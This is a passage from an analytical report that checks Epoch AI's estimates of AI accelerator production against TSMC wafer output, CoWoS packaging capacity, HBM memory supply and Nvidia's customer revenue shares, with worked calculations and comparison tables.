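The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the mix of Blackwells and Hoppers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. At a 90% yield for Blackwell and 97% for the older Hopper process, those wafers could have produced 4.8 million Blackwells or 9.9 million Hoppers. If a fifth of the wafers went to Hoppers, the total is 5.8 million chips. An analyst who assumed that half went to Hoppers would get 7.3 million, which is 27% too many.

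The same mistake has much less effect on computing power. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e and each Hopper as one, the total is 11.6 million H100e when a fifth of the wafers go to Hoppers and 10.9 million when half do. The difference is 6%, because the extra Hoppers make up for most of the missing Blackwells. So an analyst who knows the number of wafers but not the mix should trust the total in H100e more than the number of chips. If the analyst instead knows the number of chips, the H100e total depends on the mix. The calculation treats every Hopper as an H100 or H200, so it overstates computing power if some are H20s, which take up as much of a wafer but are far slower.

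### TSMC's output of logic wafers

TSMC publishes its revenue for each process generation. Dividing that revenue by an estimated price per wafer gives the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 per wafer gives about 400,000 wafers, and its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000. To allow for other manufacturers, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 85 to 95% of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below.

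SemiAnalysis has its own estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments, and they are lower in every quarter of 2025. Dividing TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis's count shows the price at which the two would agree:

| 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Difference | Price at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
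| Q2 | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

In two of the four quarters, that price is above the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI uses one price throughout, although it suggests that the average may vary from quarter to quarter as TSMC's customers and versions of the process change. That would explain why the gap varies. But Epoch AI's count is higher in every quarter, so its central price is probably also somewhat too low. Epoch AI's wafer price is even less consistent than it appears in the table, because Epoch AI uses about $19,000 for the same wafers when it estimates the cost of chips.

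These errors matter little for counting accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than went into all their accelerators. Analysts could overstate the number of accelerators several times over without exceeding the world's supply of logic wafers, but packaging capacity sets a much tighter limit.

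### TSMC's packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Trade publications and banks report estimates of the number of wafers it can process per month, usually for the end of a year. Epoch AI draws a straight line between these year-end figures and adds up the months. Using the midpoint of each range gives the following totals:

| Year | Wafers per month at year-end | Wafers in the whole year |
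|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 324,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 661,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1,035,000 |

Epoch AI's published shares imply slightly different totals of about 350,000 for 2024 and 644,000 for 2025. Multiplying the year-end monthly rate by twelve would give much larger totals, such as 840,000 for 2025, because that method includes January output from machines TSMC had not yet installed.

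Most of the year-end figures began as forecasts. In January 2025, SemiMedia (2025) published the same ranges for 2025 and 2026 as projections. Earlier forecasts were inaccurate. One report from July 2023 forecast 16,600 wafers per month by the end of 2024, less than half the figures in later reports. *Blackwell Shipments Imminent, Total CoWoS Capacity Expected to Surge by Over 70%* (2024), from the research firm TrendForce, came closer, with growth of 150% in 2024 and more than 70% in 2025. Starting from 14,500 wafers per month at the end of 2023, that growth gives about 62,000 at the end of 2025, slightly below the range Epoch AI uses.

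The table's figure for 2026 already looks too low. In January JP Morgan expected capacity to reach 115,000 wafers per month by the end of the year, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support*. In September AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000, with a plan to reach 260,000 by 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) is based on market talk. If the 130,000 is right, TSMC's capacity in 2026 adds up to about 1.23 million wafers, which is 19% more than in the table and enough for an extra 2.5 million chips the size of a B200.

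Banks use the same arithmetic to forecast shipments. JP Morgan raised its forecast of Google's TPU shipments to 3.7 million partly because it had raised its forecast of 2026 capacity by 8%. An error in the capacity forecast therefore causes an error in the TPU forecast.

### De Vries-Gao's estimate

In a 2025 paper in *Joule*, Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam used CoWoS packaging capacity to estimate AI's electricity use. *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'*, from w.media, describes the paper. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, also by de Vries-Gao, sets out a calculation of this kind in full. The calculation is useful because it starts from capacity rather than Nvidia's revenue.

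For 2024, de Vries-Gao starts with 480,000 wafers and subtracts those needed for Blackwell, for Broadcom's customers, for half a million AMD chips, and for 1.75 million H100s. That leaves about 147,000 wafers, which de Vries-Gao assigns entirely to the H200, giving 1.3 million H200s.

Two of the inputs are doubtful. The 480,000 figure is the highest year-end rate multiplied by twelve, which is 48% more than the 324,000 from the straight-line method. De Vries-Gao chose the highest figures to capture the upper limit of the environmental impact. The calculation also assumes that a wafer holds only nine H100s, which can't be right if the same wafer holds 14 of the much larger Blackwells, as the appendix's figures imply.

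The two errors partly cancel out. Correcting only the number of Hoppers per wafer, to 27, would give over seven million H200s from the leftover wafers. Correcting the capacity as well lowers this to 3.7 million, which is still implausible because Huang put Nvidia's sales of all Hoppers outside China at four million by late 2025. The remaining problem is that the calculation assigns every leftover wafer to the H200, even though Nvidia also sold about a million H20s in 2024, by TrendForce's estimate, and TSMC may not have filled all of its capacity. The plausible answer of 1.3 million is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were right.

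### Comparisons with other estimates of CoWoS use

Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, converting the chip numbers from its revenue model into CoWoS wafers and comparing the result with other analysts' figures. The table includes a figure for Nvidia from the bank UBS, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA's CoWoS demand is expected to see a massive yearly rise* reported. UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40% more than in 2025, so its figure for 2025 must have been about 490,000.

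| Designer and year | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Epoch AI compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | 3% lower |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | about 490,000 (UBS) | 23% lower |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | 9% higher |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 6% higher |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, all of Broadcom) | 27% lower |
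| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, all of Broadcom) | 16% lower |

Epoch AI's and JP Morgan's figures agree well for Nvidia in 2024 and for AMD, but the agreement supports the number of chips, the packages per wafer and the yield only in combination. If Epoch AI overestimated both the number of chips and the number that fit on each wafer by 10%, its wafer count would still be correct. JP Morgan does not publish its method, and the agreement would be weaker evidence if both estimates relied on the same industry reports.

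JP Morgan's wafer estimates for Broadcom should be higher than Epoch AI's for Google, because Broadcom also supplies other companies, including Meta. The gap in 2025 is 15,000 wafers, which Broadcom's other customers could plausibly have used. The gap in 2024 is 19,000, more than a quarter of Broadcom's total. Either those customers took a larger share in 2024, or one of the two estimates for that year is wrong. Global Semi Research puts Google's use in 2025 at about 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure.

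Epoch AI also points out that its estimate of Google's share of the 2025 total, 13%, matches a figure published by SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website. But SemiWiki's figure is for Broadcom, so the match is inexact. SemiMedia had the same percentages in January 2025, so they are forecasts of demand rather than measurements of use.

The most serious disagreement is with the UBS figure. If it is correct, either Nvidia had many more chips in production than Epoch AI estimates, or each wafer held fewer chips. The figure could also include orders that TSMC did not fill.

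### Matching production to sales

Some of the chips sold in a quarter come from wafers made in an earlier one, so Epoch AI applies its average lags of ten weeks for logic wafers and eight for packaging. The first lag starts when the wafer is finished, because TSMC records revenue when it ships finished wafers. The second starts when the chip enters the packaging line, because CoWoS figures describe how many wafers the line can take in.

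For Amazon's Trainium2, the adjustment puts the number of chips packaged in the last quarter of 2025 11% above the number Amazon received. Epoch AI estimates shipments of 335,000 chips that quarter and projects 390,000 for the next. If two-thirds of the chips shipped each quarter are packaged the quarter before, the packaging line handled a third of the 335,000 and two-thirds of the 390,000, or about 372,000 chips.

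The 390,000 figure was a projection, and Epoch AI allows for an error of 30% either way. That error alone would put the number of chips in packaging between 294,000 and 450,000. The latest quarter in any production estimate relies on projection in this way, because chips still on the line have not yet appeared in anyone's sales. For Google, Epoch AI used Broadcom's revenue forecast to estimate 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with an interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

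A fixed lag can also fail when a customer orders wafers early. In 2023 TSMC had spare capacity for logic wafers but not for packaging. Patel, Xie and Wong reported that Nvidia ordered many H100 wafers well before it could use them. TSMC kept such wafers almost finished in a "die bank" and recorded the revenue only after completing them. Measuring the lag from the completed wafer, as Epoch AI does here, largely avoids this problem. Another Epoch AI analysis instead uses a lag of 16 weeks from die fabrication. It puts the four designers' share of logic wafers in 2025 at 12% rather than 10%, but it also differs in other assumptions.

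### Chips made but not sold

Some chips stay in the designer's inventory for longer than the usual lag, so the analyst has to add them to a count based on revenue. Nvidia reports its inventory in dollars. Because accounting rules value inventory at cost, Epoch AI divides this figure by the estimated cost of making a chip, rather than the selling price, to get the number of chips.

In late January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished goods. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs make up 70 to 80% of Nvidia's inventory. If the share is 75%, the finished GPUs cost $6.6 billion to make. About $2.4 billion of that was for 700,000 unsold H200s, at $3,480 each. The other $4.2 billion would be enough for 650,000 B200s at $6,400 each. Dividing the $4.2 billion by a selling price of $37,000, instead of by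 the production cost, would give only about 110,000.

The true number is probably below 650,000, because Epoch AI assumes that three-quarters of the finished Blackwells were B300s, which cost more. The GPU share of finished goods is also a guess based on Nvidia's revenue. If they were all GPUs, the same calculation would give a million B200s.

Unfinished chips are harder to account for because some are only dies, while others already have their memory and have used packaging capacity. Epoch AI assumes that 70% had reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82%, whereas its other analysis assumes half. The date of the accounts adds further error because Nvidia's financial year ended almost four weeks into January, so some of the work belongs to 2026.

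According to Nvidia's accounts, its inventory was $10.1 billion in January 2025 and more than doubled over the next year. The growth suggests that production exceeded sales, although higher memory prices would also raise the value of the inventory without adding any chips.

Inventory is a much poorer guide for the other designers. AMD's inventory covers many products besides accelerators, and Epoch AI puts the accelerators' share at 15 to 70%. AMD's $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026 could have included between $0.4 billion and $1.8 billion of Instinct chips. Google and Amazon have almost no such inventory because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI leaves out that stock, so it probably understates what the two companies use.

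### The H20 write-down

A write-down reduces the value of chips in a company's accounts, but the chips still exist. After the US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a charge of $4.5 billion. Dividing the whole charge by the cost of an H20 would give about 1.5 million unsold chips.

That would be wrong because, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter, only $1.9 billion of the charge was for H20 products in inventory. The other $2.6 billion was for purchase obligations, which are orders that Nvidia had placed with suppliers and could no longer use. Epoch AI correctly starts from the $1.9 billion and divides it by its estimate of the cost of an H20, which gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

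Reuters later reported a stock of the same size, according to TrendForce (2025). The agreement is encouraging, and a stock of that size implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip, which is reasonable compared with $3,480 for an H200, which has more memory. But the filing's inventory note does not separate finished from unfinished H20s. If many were unfinished, the $1.9 billion covered more chips than Epoch AI estimates, and some of them had not yet used any packaging capacity.

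Epoch AI adds the H20s back into production separately, because they no longer appear at full value in Nvidia's inventory. It does the same for the MI308X, which AMD wrote down by $800 million in 2025. AMD reversed $360 million of that write-down when it received licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI leaves those sales out of its usual calculation because it has already counted the chips in the write-down.

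### The unsold H200s

The figure of 700,000 H200s comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). It isn't clear whether the figure includes GH200s, which combine Hopper GPUs with a processor. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions another 100,000 GH200s and describes each as containing two H200s, but elsewhere refers to a combined stock of 700,000. If the GH200s were extra, and each did contain two GPUs, the total would be 900,000.

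At 27 chips per wafer and a 97% yield, 700,000 H200s used about 27,000 CoWoS wafers, or 4% of TSMC's capacity in 2025. Epoch AI has to guess when those wafers were used. It assigns 45% of the chips to the third quarter, reasoning that Nvidia would have already sold older chips and that Blackwell had displaced most H200 production by the end of the year.

### The ceiling check

Once production is on the same basis as capacity, it can be checked against capacity, because the designers cannot have used more packaging than TSMC had. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters as TSMC expanded.

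The 99% looks high because it leaves only 1% for everyone else, while SemiMedia's forecast gave Intel 2% of demand for the year and Xilinx, AMD's maker of programmable chips, another 1%. Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. In a meaningful share of those runs, the four designers used more packaging than existed in that quarter. For 2025 as a whole, this happened in almost none of the runs.

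Timing could explain the problem. The roughly 650,000 unsold H20s would have needed about 25,000 wafers, almost a fifth of TSMC's capacity in the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI spreads their completion over the five months to April, but nobody outside the companies knows the true dates. Moving a fifth of those chips into a different quarter would change the share by about four percentage points. That is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* recommends relying on annual totals when a single quarter looks odd.

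The check can show only that an estimate is too high, and it is no more precise than the capacity figure. Epoch AI's year-end capacity ranges extend about 7% either side of their midpoints. Even in the tightest quarter, the true number of chips could therefore have been about 8% above Epoch AI's estimate without exceeding TSMC's capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, when the estimated chips used 84% of capacity, the true number could have been 19% above the estimate with no change to the capacity figure.

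A large disagreement is easier to test. If Nvidia used 490,000 wafers in 2025, as UBS's forecast implies, and the other three used what Epoch AI estimates, the four used about 670,000 in total. Epoch AI puts the supply at about 644,000. An error in the capacity estimate could explain an excess that small, so the check does not rule out the UBS figure. But the UBS figure and Epoch AI's estimates for the other three can both be right only if TSMC had more capacity than Epoch AI assumes or some of Nvidia's packaging took place elsewhere.

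Companies other than TSMC may package some accelerators. In 2024 DIGITIMES expected ASE and Amkor to have a combined capacity of 17,000 wafers per month for CoWoS and similar processes by the end of 2025, compared with over 65,000 at TSMC. If they packaged many accelerators, the limit based on TSMC alone would be too low. Shortages can also be missed by looking only at total capacity, because Blackwell uses a newer version of the process than Hopper does. In mid-2025 stocks built up in the older version while the newer one remained scarce, so TSMC could have had spare capacity overall but been unable to package more Blackwells.

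*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that CoWoS remained in short supply. The capacity ceiling should therefore be a useful test of estimates for this year, provided that analysts replace the old 2026 figure of 1.04 million wafers with 1.23 million. If they use the old figure, they could reject a correct estimate.

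## Estimates from high-bandwidth memory

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also sets an upper limit on chip production, and some of the figures needed to estimate that limit are easier to find than those for packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM, and chip designers publish how many gigabytes each accelerator carries. HBM also has little use outside AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. If an analyst's count of these four companies' chips is a fifth too high, those chips would probably need more memory than the suppliers sold.

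Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of check among the purposes of its data. The chip numbers come from Epoch AI's sales model and the supply figures come from memory makers and their analysts, so an error in the price of a GPU would affect only the chip numbers.

### Memory per chip

Estimates of total HBM supply are usually in dollars, so the analyst converts chips into dollars of memory:

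HBM demand = units × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

As with dies, the yield allows for what is lost in failed packages.

A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation of memory that most new accelerators used in 2025. Epoch AI prices HBM3E at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. At $15 the memory costs $4,320, and at a packaging yield of 90% Nvidia must buy $4,800 of memory for each working chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and needs about $1,240 of memory at the same price and a 97% yield. A billion dollars of memory is therefore enough for 208,000 B300s or 808,000 H100s.

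The mix of chips matters even more here than it does for packaging. Converting to computing power does not solve the problem, because the 208,000 B300s come to about 520,000 H100e, far less than the 808,000 H100s. If the Hoppers were H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, the same money would buy memory for only 459,000 of them. The split between H100s and H200s is unknown, so the memory in an average Hopper must also be estimated.

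Reported HBM3E prices also differ. TweakTown's *SK hynix 'drastically' raises next-gen HBM4 supply price* relays a Korean report that a 12-layer HBM3E stack cost in the $300s. At 36 gigabytes per stack, as in the B300, that is $8 to $11 per gigabyte. In August 2026 Fubon Research put HBM3E at $17 to $18 per gigabyte, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (2026).

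The total supply of HBM helps narrow down the price. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, out of a total supply of about $35 billion. If prices were a third lower, the same chips would have used $21 billion, leaving 40% of the year's supply with no known buyer, which is hard to believe when SK Hynix and Micron had sold out. If prices were a sixth higher, the chips would have needed $36.8 billion, more than the whole market. So a price near $15 fits best if the number of chips is right, but a higher price with fewer chips would fit just as well.

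### The size of the market

To estimate how much HBM all suppliers sold in a quarter, Epoch AI starts from one of them:

global HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reports growth of nearly 50% the next quarter, which implies revenue of roughly $1.5 billion. Epoch AI puts the world market in the second calendar quarter at $7.9 billion. The two figures are consistent if Micron's share was 19%. A share of 17% would imply a market of $8.8 billion, and 21% would imply $7.1 billion. The shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, and are also estimates.

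SK Hynix has a much larger market share, so an error of two percentage points in that share changes the estimate less. But the analyst must first calculate its HBM revenue from its revenue for DRAM, the broader category of working memory that includes the ordinary kind in PCs and servers. The company said HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. The analyst multiplies each quarter's DRAM revenue by that percentage, then divides by market share.

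Epoch AI picks whichever supplier's figures are most informative for each quarter, with these results:

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Q2 | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Q3 | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Q4 | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Year | $18.4 billion | $35.1 billion |

The annual totals are close to Micron's estimates of the market, which were about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI used Micron's totals to check the quarterly figures as it built them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It also does little to confirm the figure for any single quarter. If $500 million of the sales in the last quarter of 2025 belonged in the first quarter, the annual total would be the same, but the first-quarter figure would be 8% higher.

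Demand is also harder to assign to quarters. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of unused HBM in January 2026, and it guesses that Nvidia bought 70% of this in the last quarter of 2025. If Nvidia bought only half of it then, the four designers' share of that quarter's supply would fall from 97% to between 94% and 95%.

Analysts can also mistakenly correct for timing twice. Epoch AI now assigns memory to the quarter in which designers used it and compares the result with the calendar year's supply. An earlier Epoch AI analysis instead shifted the supply window to about November 2024 to November 2025 and estimated the market at $31.6 billion. Dividing the current demand estimate of $31.5 billion by that older total would apply both corrections and wrongly suggest that the four designers used nearly all the world's HBM.

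### Comparison with TrendForce

TrendForce has its own estimates of who used the HBM sold in 2025, by value:

| Designer | Epoch AI | TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 5% |

The agreement on Nvidia is good evidence for Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's memory use, because a 10% error would have moved the share by seven percentage points. It is weaker evidence for the number of chips, because an overestimate of chips offset by an underestimate of memory per chip would give the same share.

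TrendForce's estimate of AMD's share is over 40% higher than Epoch AI's, but AMD's revenue is consistent with such a wide range of shipments that either estimate could be right.

Amazon's case is easier to judge. TrendForce's share for Amazon is a third higher than Epoch AI's. If the whole difference were extra chips, Amazon would have received about 360,000 more Trainium2s in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, but Amazon's own count of 1.4 million is too low for that to be true. Some of the gap may come from rounding, and some from memory that Amazon's suppliers had bought for chips they had not yet made.

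The two estimates differ most in the remainder. Small differences in their figures for AMD, Google and Amazon are enough to nearly double the memory attributed to everyone else, from about $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

### Reading the residual

The residual is total supply minus the memory that the designers in the estimate used. In the last quarter of 2024 it was about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion, or over a third. Epoch AI connects this with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated how much Samsung shipped to China that month, and Epoch AI values those shipments at $1.3 to $1.7 billion. In the following quarter the residual fell to about $940 million, or 15% of supply. This drop of $1.7 billion is close to the value of the December shipments.

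The fall is better evidence of stockpiling than the residual's size. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 64 to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, which leaves about a third of supply unexplained. A rush in December cannot explain the gap in earlier quarters. Chinese companies may have begun buying sooner, but other designers also used HBM, and Epoch AI may have underestimated use by the four it tracks.

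A modest timing error could also explain much of the fall. Suppose the designers used $500 million of memory in late 2024 that Epoch AI assigns to early 2025, about 9% of their use in that quarter. The residual would then fall from 29% to 22% between the two quarters, instead of from 35% to 15%. Such an error is quite possible, because Epoch AI assumes that memory enters a chip 8 weeks before the sale, the shortest lag in its range of 8 to 16 weeks. Stockpiling still probably explains part of the residual, since the estimate of Samsung's shipments does not depend on it. But the residual is too uncertain to be used to measure the stockpile.

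A residual is not the same as spare supply, because it includes memory bought by companies that Epoch AI does not track. Meta and Huawei are two of these, and TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) describes both as emerging buyers. The residual also includes any memory that Google's and Amazon's partners hold in stock. Broadcom is one such partner, and Samsung supplied over 60% of Google's HBM through it in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Supplies 60%+ of Google TPU HBM3E* (2025).

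For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a probability of around 5% that the four designers' demand exceeded supply. In about 500 of the model's 10,000 runs, the chips need more memory than the suppliers sold, so at least one input in each of those runs is almost certainly wrong. The 5% is therefore not the chance of a shortage. In the other 95% of runs some memory is left over, which is why Epoch AI thinks the annual residual is probably real.

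The 5% reflects only the errors included in the model. If the market in 2025 was $33 billion instead of $35 billion, the central estimate of the residual would fall from 10% to under 5%, and demand would exceed supply in many more runs. If Epoch AI's memory prices were all 10% too low, the four designers would have used 99% of supply.

### Prices and supply in 2026

Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the HBM3E price they use will soon be out of date. Suppliers normally set HBM prices once a year. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) report that by December 2025 the company had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would sell in 2026. The average price for 2026 therefore changed little. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) gives TrendForce's estimate as $1.74 per gigabit, or about $13.90 per gigabyte. TrendForce's figure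 in November was $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13.40 per gigabyte, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026).

The broker Sinolink Securities expected the HBM market to grow by 58% in 2026, to $54.6 billion, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026). At TrendForce's average prices, that would buy about four billion gigabytes, some 70% more than $35 billion would have bought in 2025 at $15 per gigabyte. This is consistent with TrendForce's (2025) forecast of over 70% growth in HBM use. That much memory would be enough for 13 to 14 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. The 1.23 million CoWoS wafers estimated for 2026 could hold about 17 million B200-sized packages, so memory may be the tighter limit in 2026.

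Sinolink said that HBM cost four to five times as much on the spot market as under contract. An analyst who used spot prices would get a fifth to a quarter of the true number of chips.

The opposite error is likely in 2027, when TrendForce expects the average price to reach about $30 per gigabyte. Dividing 2027 revenue by the 2026 price would more than double the estimated number of chips. Part of the increase comes from the switch to HBM4, the next generation of memory, for which reported prices already differ. TweakTown's report puts a stack in the $500s, while *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that Samsung wanted about $700. Fubon's estimate for Nvidia is $31 to $32 per gigabyte, or over $1,100 for a 36-gigabyte stack. That price looks more like a forecast for 2027, because large purchases at that level would be hard to reconcile with TrendForce's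 2026 average.

Errors in memory prices also affect estimates based on the cost of a chip's parts, such as Epoch AI's estimates of TPU prices. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the four designers' spending on components by late 2025.

The method for measuring supply has a separate problem. Ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive, so using an old figure for HBM's share of DRAM revenue can overstate HBM revenue. In January 2026 analysts expected SK Hynix's revenue per bit to rise by 78% that year for ordinary DRAM and by far less for HBM, according to S&P Global (2026). Suppose a supplier earns $10 billion from DRAM, 40% of it from HBM. If the price of ordinary DRAM doubles, DRAM revenue rises to $16 billion while HBM revenue stays at $4 billion. Applying the old 40% would give $6.4 billion, which is 60% too high, and the error would carry over to the estimate of the world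 market.

Counterpoint forecasts that SK Hynix will make 47% of HBM shipments in 2026, Samsung 32% and Micron 20%, according to 권. These are shares of volume, so dividing a company's revenue by its share can give the wrong market size. If SK Hynix sells at 10% below the average price, its share of revenue is only 42%, and dividing its revenue by 47% would underestimate the market by 10%.

Even the amount of memory per chip is becoming less certain. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that custom AI chips will move from 96 or 192 gigabytes to 216 or 288 during 2026, and lists 384 gigabytes for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. But TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that by August Nvidia was considering four memory configurations for that chip, including stacks of 8 layers instead of 12.

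With the same number of stacks and the same memory dies, the 8-layer version would have a third less memory than the 12-layer version, so a given number of gigabytes would be enough for 50% more GPUs. For a given amount of money spent on memory, the gain would be 25 to 36%, because 8-layer stacks should cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte, according to 박 (2026), *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*.

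Supply forecasts can also be wrong if suppliers change what they make. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) cites Korean reports from June 2026 that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4 and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM. An analyst who counted those lines as HBM capacity would set the ceiling too high.

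## Counts from the buyers' side

Production figures limit how many chips a seller can have shipped. Purchases give another check on the total, because a few large companies buy most accelerators. If an analyst knows how many chips those companies bought, and what share of sales they made up, the total follows:

total sold = chips bought by known customers ÷ those customers' share of sales

If five companies bought 1.5 million chips and accounted for half of the seller's sales, the seller shipped three million. For Nvidia, neither figure is public in quite this form. The company reports customers' shares of its revenue rather than of the chips it sells. The chip counts come from research firms, occasional remarks by buyers, capital spending (what companies spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers), and the electrical capacity of data centres.

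### Nvidia's customer shares

Nvidia has told investors since 2024 that large cloud companies make up about half of its data-centre revenue, but the group it describes keeps changing. In May 2026 it began to publish revenue for a group called Hyperscale, and recalculated the previous two years to match. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) defines Hyperscale as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The table compares the older statements, which Epoch AI collected, with the shares implied by the recalculated revenue.

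| Quarter ending | Group named at the time | Share stated at the time | Hyperscale share, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | about 45% | 40% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% | 54% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% | 45% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% | 58% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | slightly over 50% | 54% |

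Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. If the four made up 50% of sales and Meta another 10%, the five companies' 1.5 million chips would imply total sales of 2.5 million. Using the four companies' 50% share instead would give three million.

The recalculated figures cast some doubt on that reading. A group that includes Meta should have a larger share than one without it, but its share was smaller in July 2024 and April 2025. Either the older group included customers that Nvidia now counts elsewhere, probably smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, or Nvidia has changed its estimate of who received the hardware it sold through server makers. The discrepancy can be small over a full year. For the year to January 2026, Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at over 55%, and Nvidia's table gives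 54.5%. The gap was larger the year before, when Epoch AI's shares add up to about 53% and Nvidia's table gives 46.7%.

Rounding also causes errors. Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia's finance chief described customers outside the hyperscalers as "roughly half" of the data-centre business. S&P Global (2026) put hyperscale revenue that quarter at $48.7 billion, or 55% of the total. By October it was $60.1 billion, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). An analyst who divided the hyperscalers' purchases by 50% instead of 56% would overestimate Nvidia's total by 12%.

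A share of revenue also understates the hyperscalers' share of chips, because they pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

SemiAnalysis reported that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller AI clouds do. Epoch AI therefore raises its hyperscaler counts by a factor of 1.03 to 1.06, with h at 50%.

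### The disagreement about 2024

In December 2024, the research firm Omdia published the best-known counts of individual buyers' chips. It estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs that year, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000, according to DCD's *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* (2024). Epoch AI also cites an Omdia figure of 125,000 for Oracle. The five estimates add up to about 1.2 million.

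Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024. If the five companies bought 50 to 55% of them, they received 1.35 to 1.5 million, which is 13 to 24% more than Omdia counted. The table applies Epoch AI's share for each company.

| Company | Omdia's count | Share of data-centre revenue, Epoch AI | That share of 2.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 21% | 567,000 |
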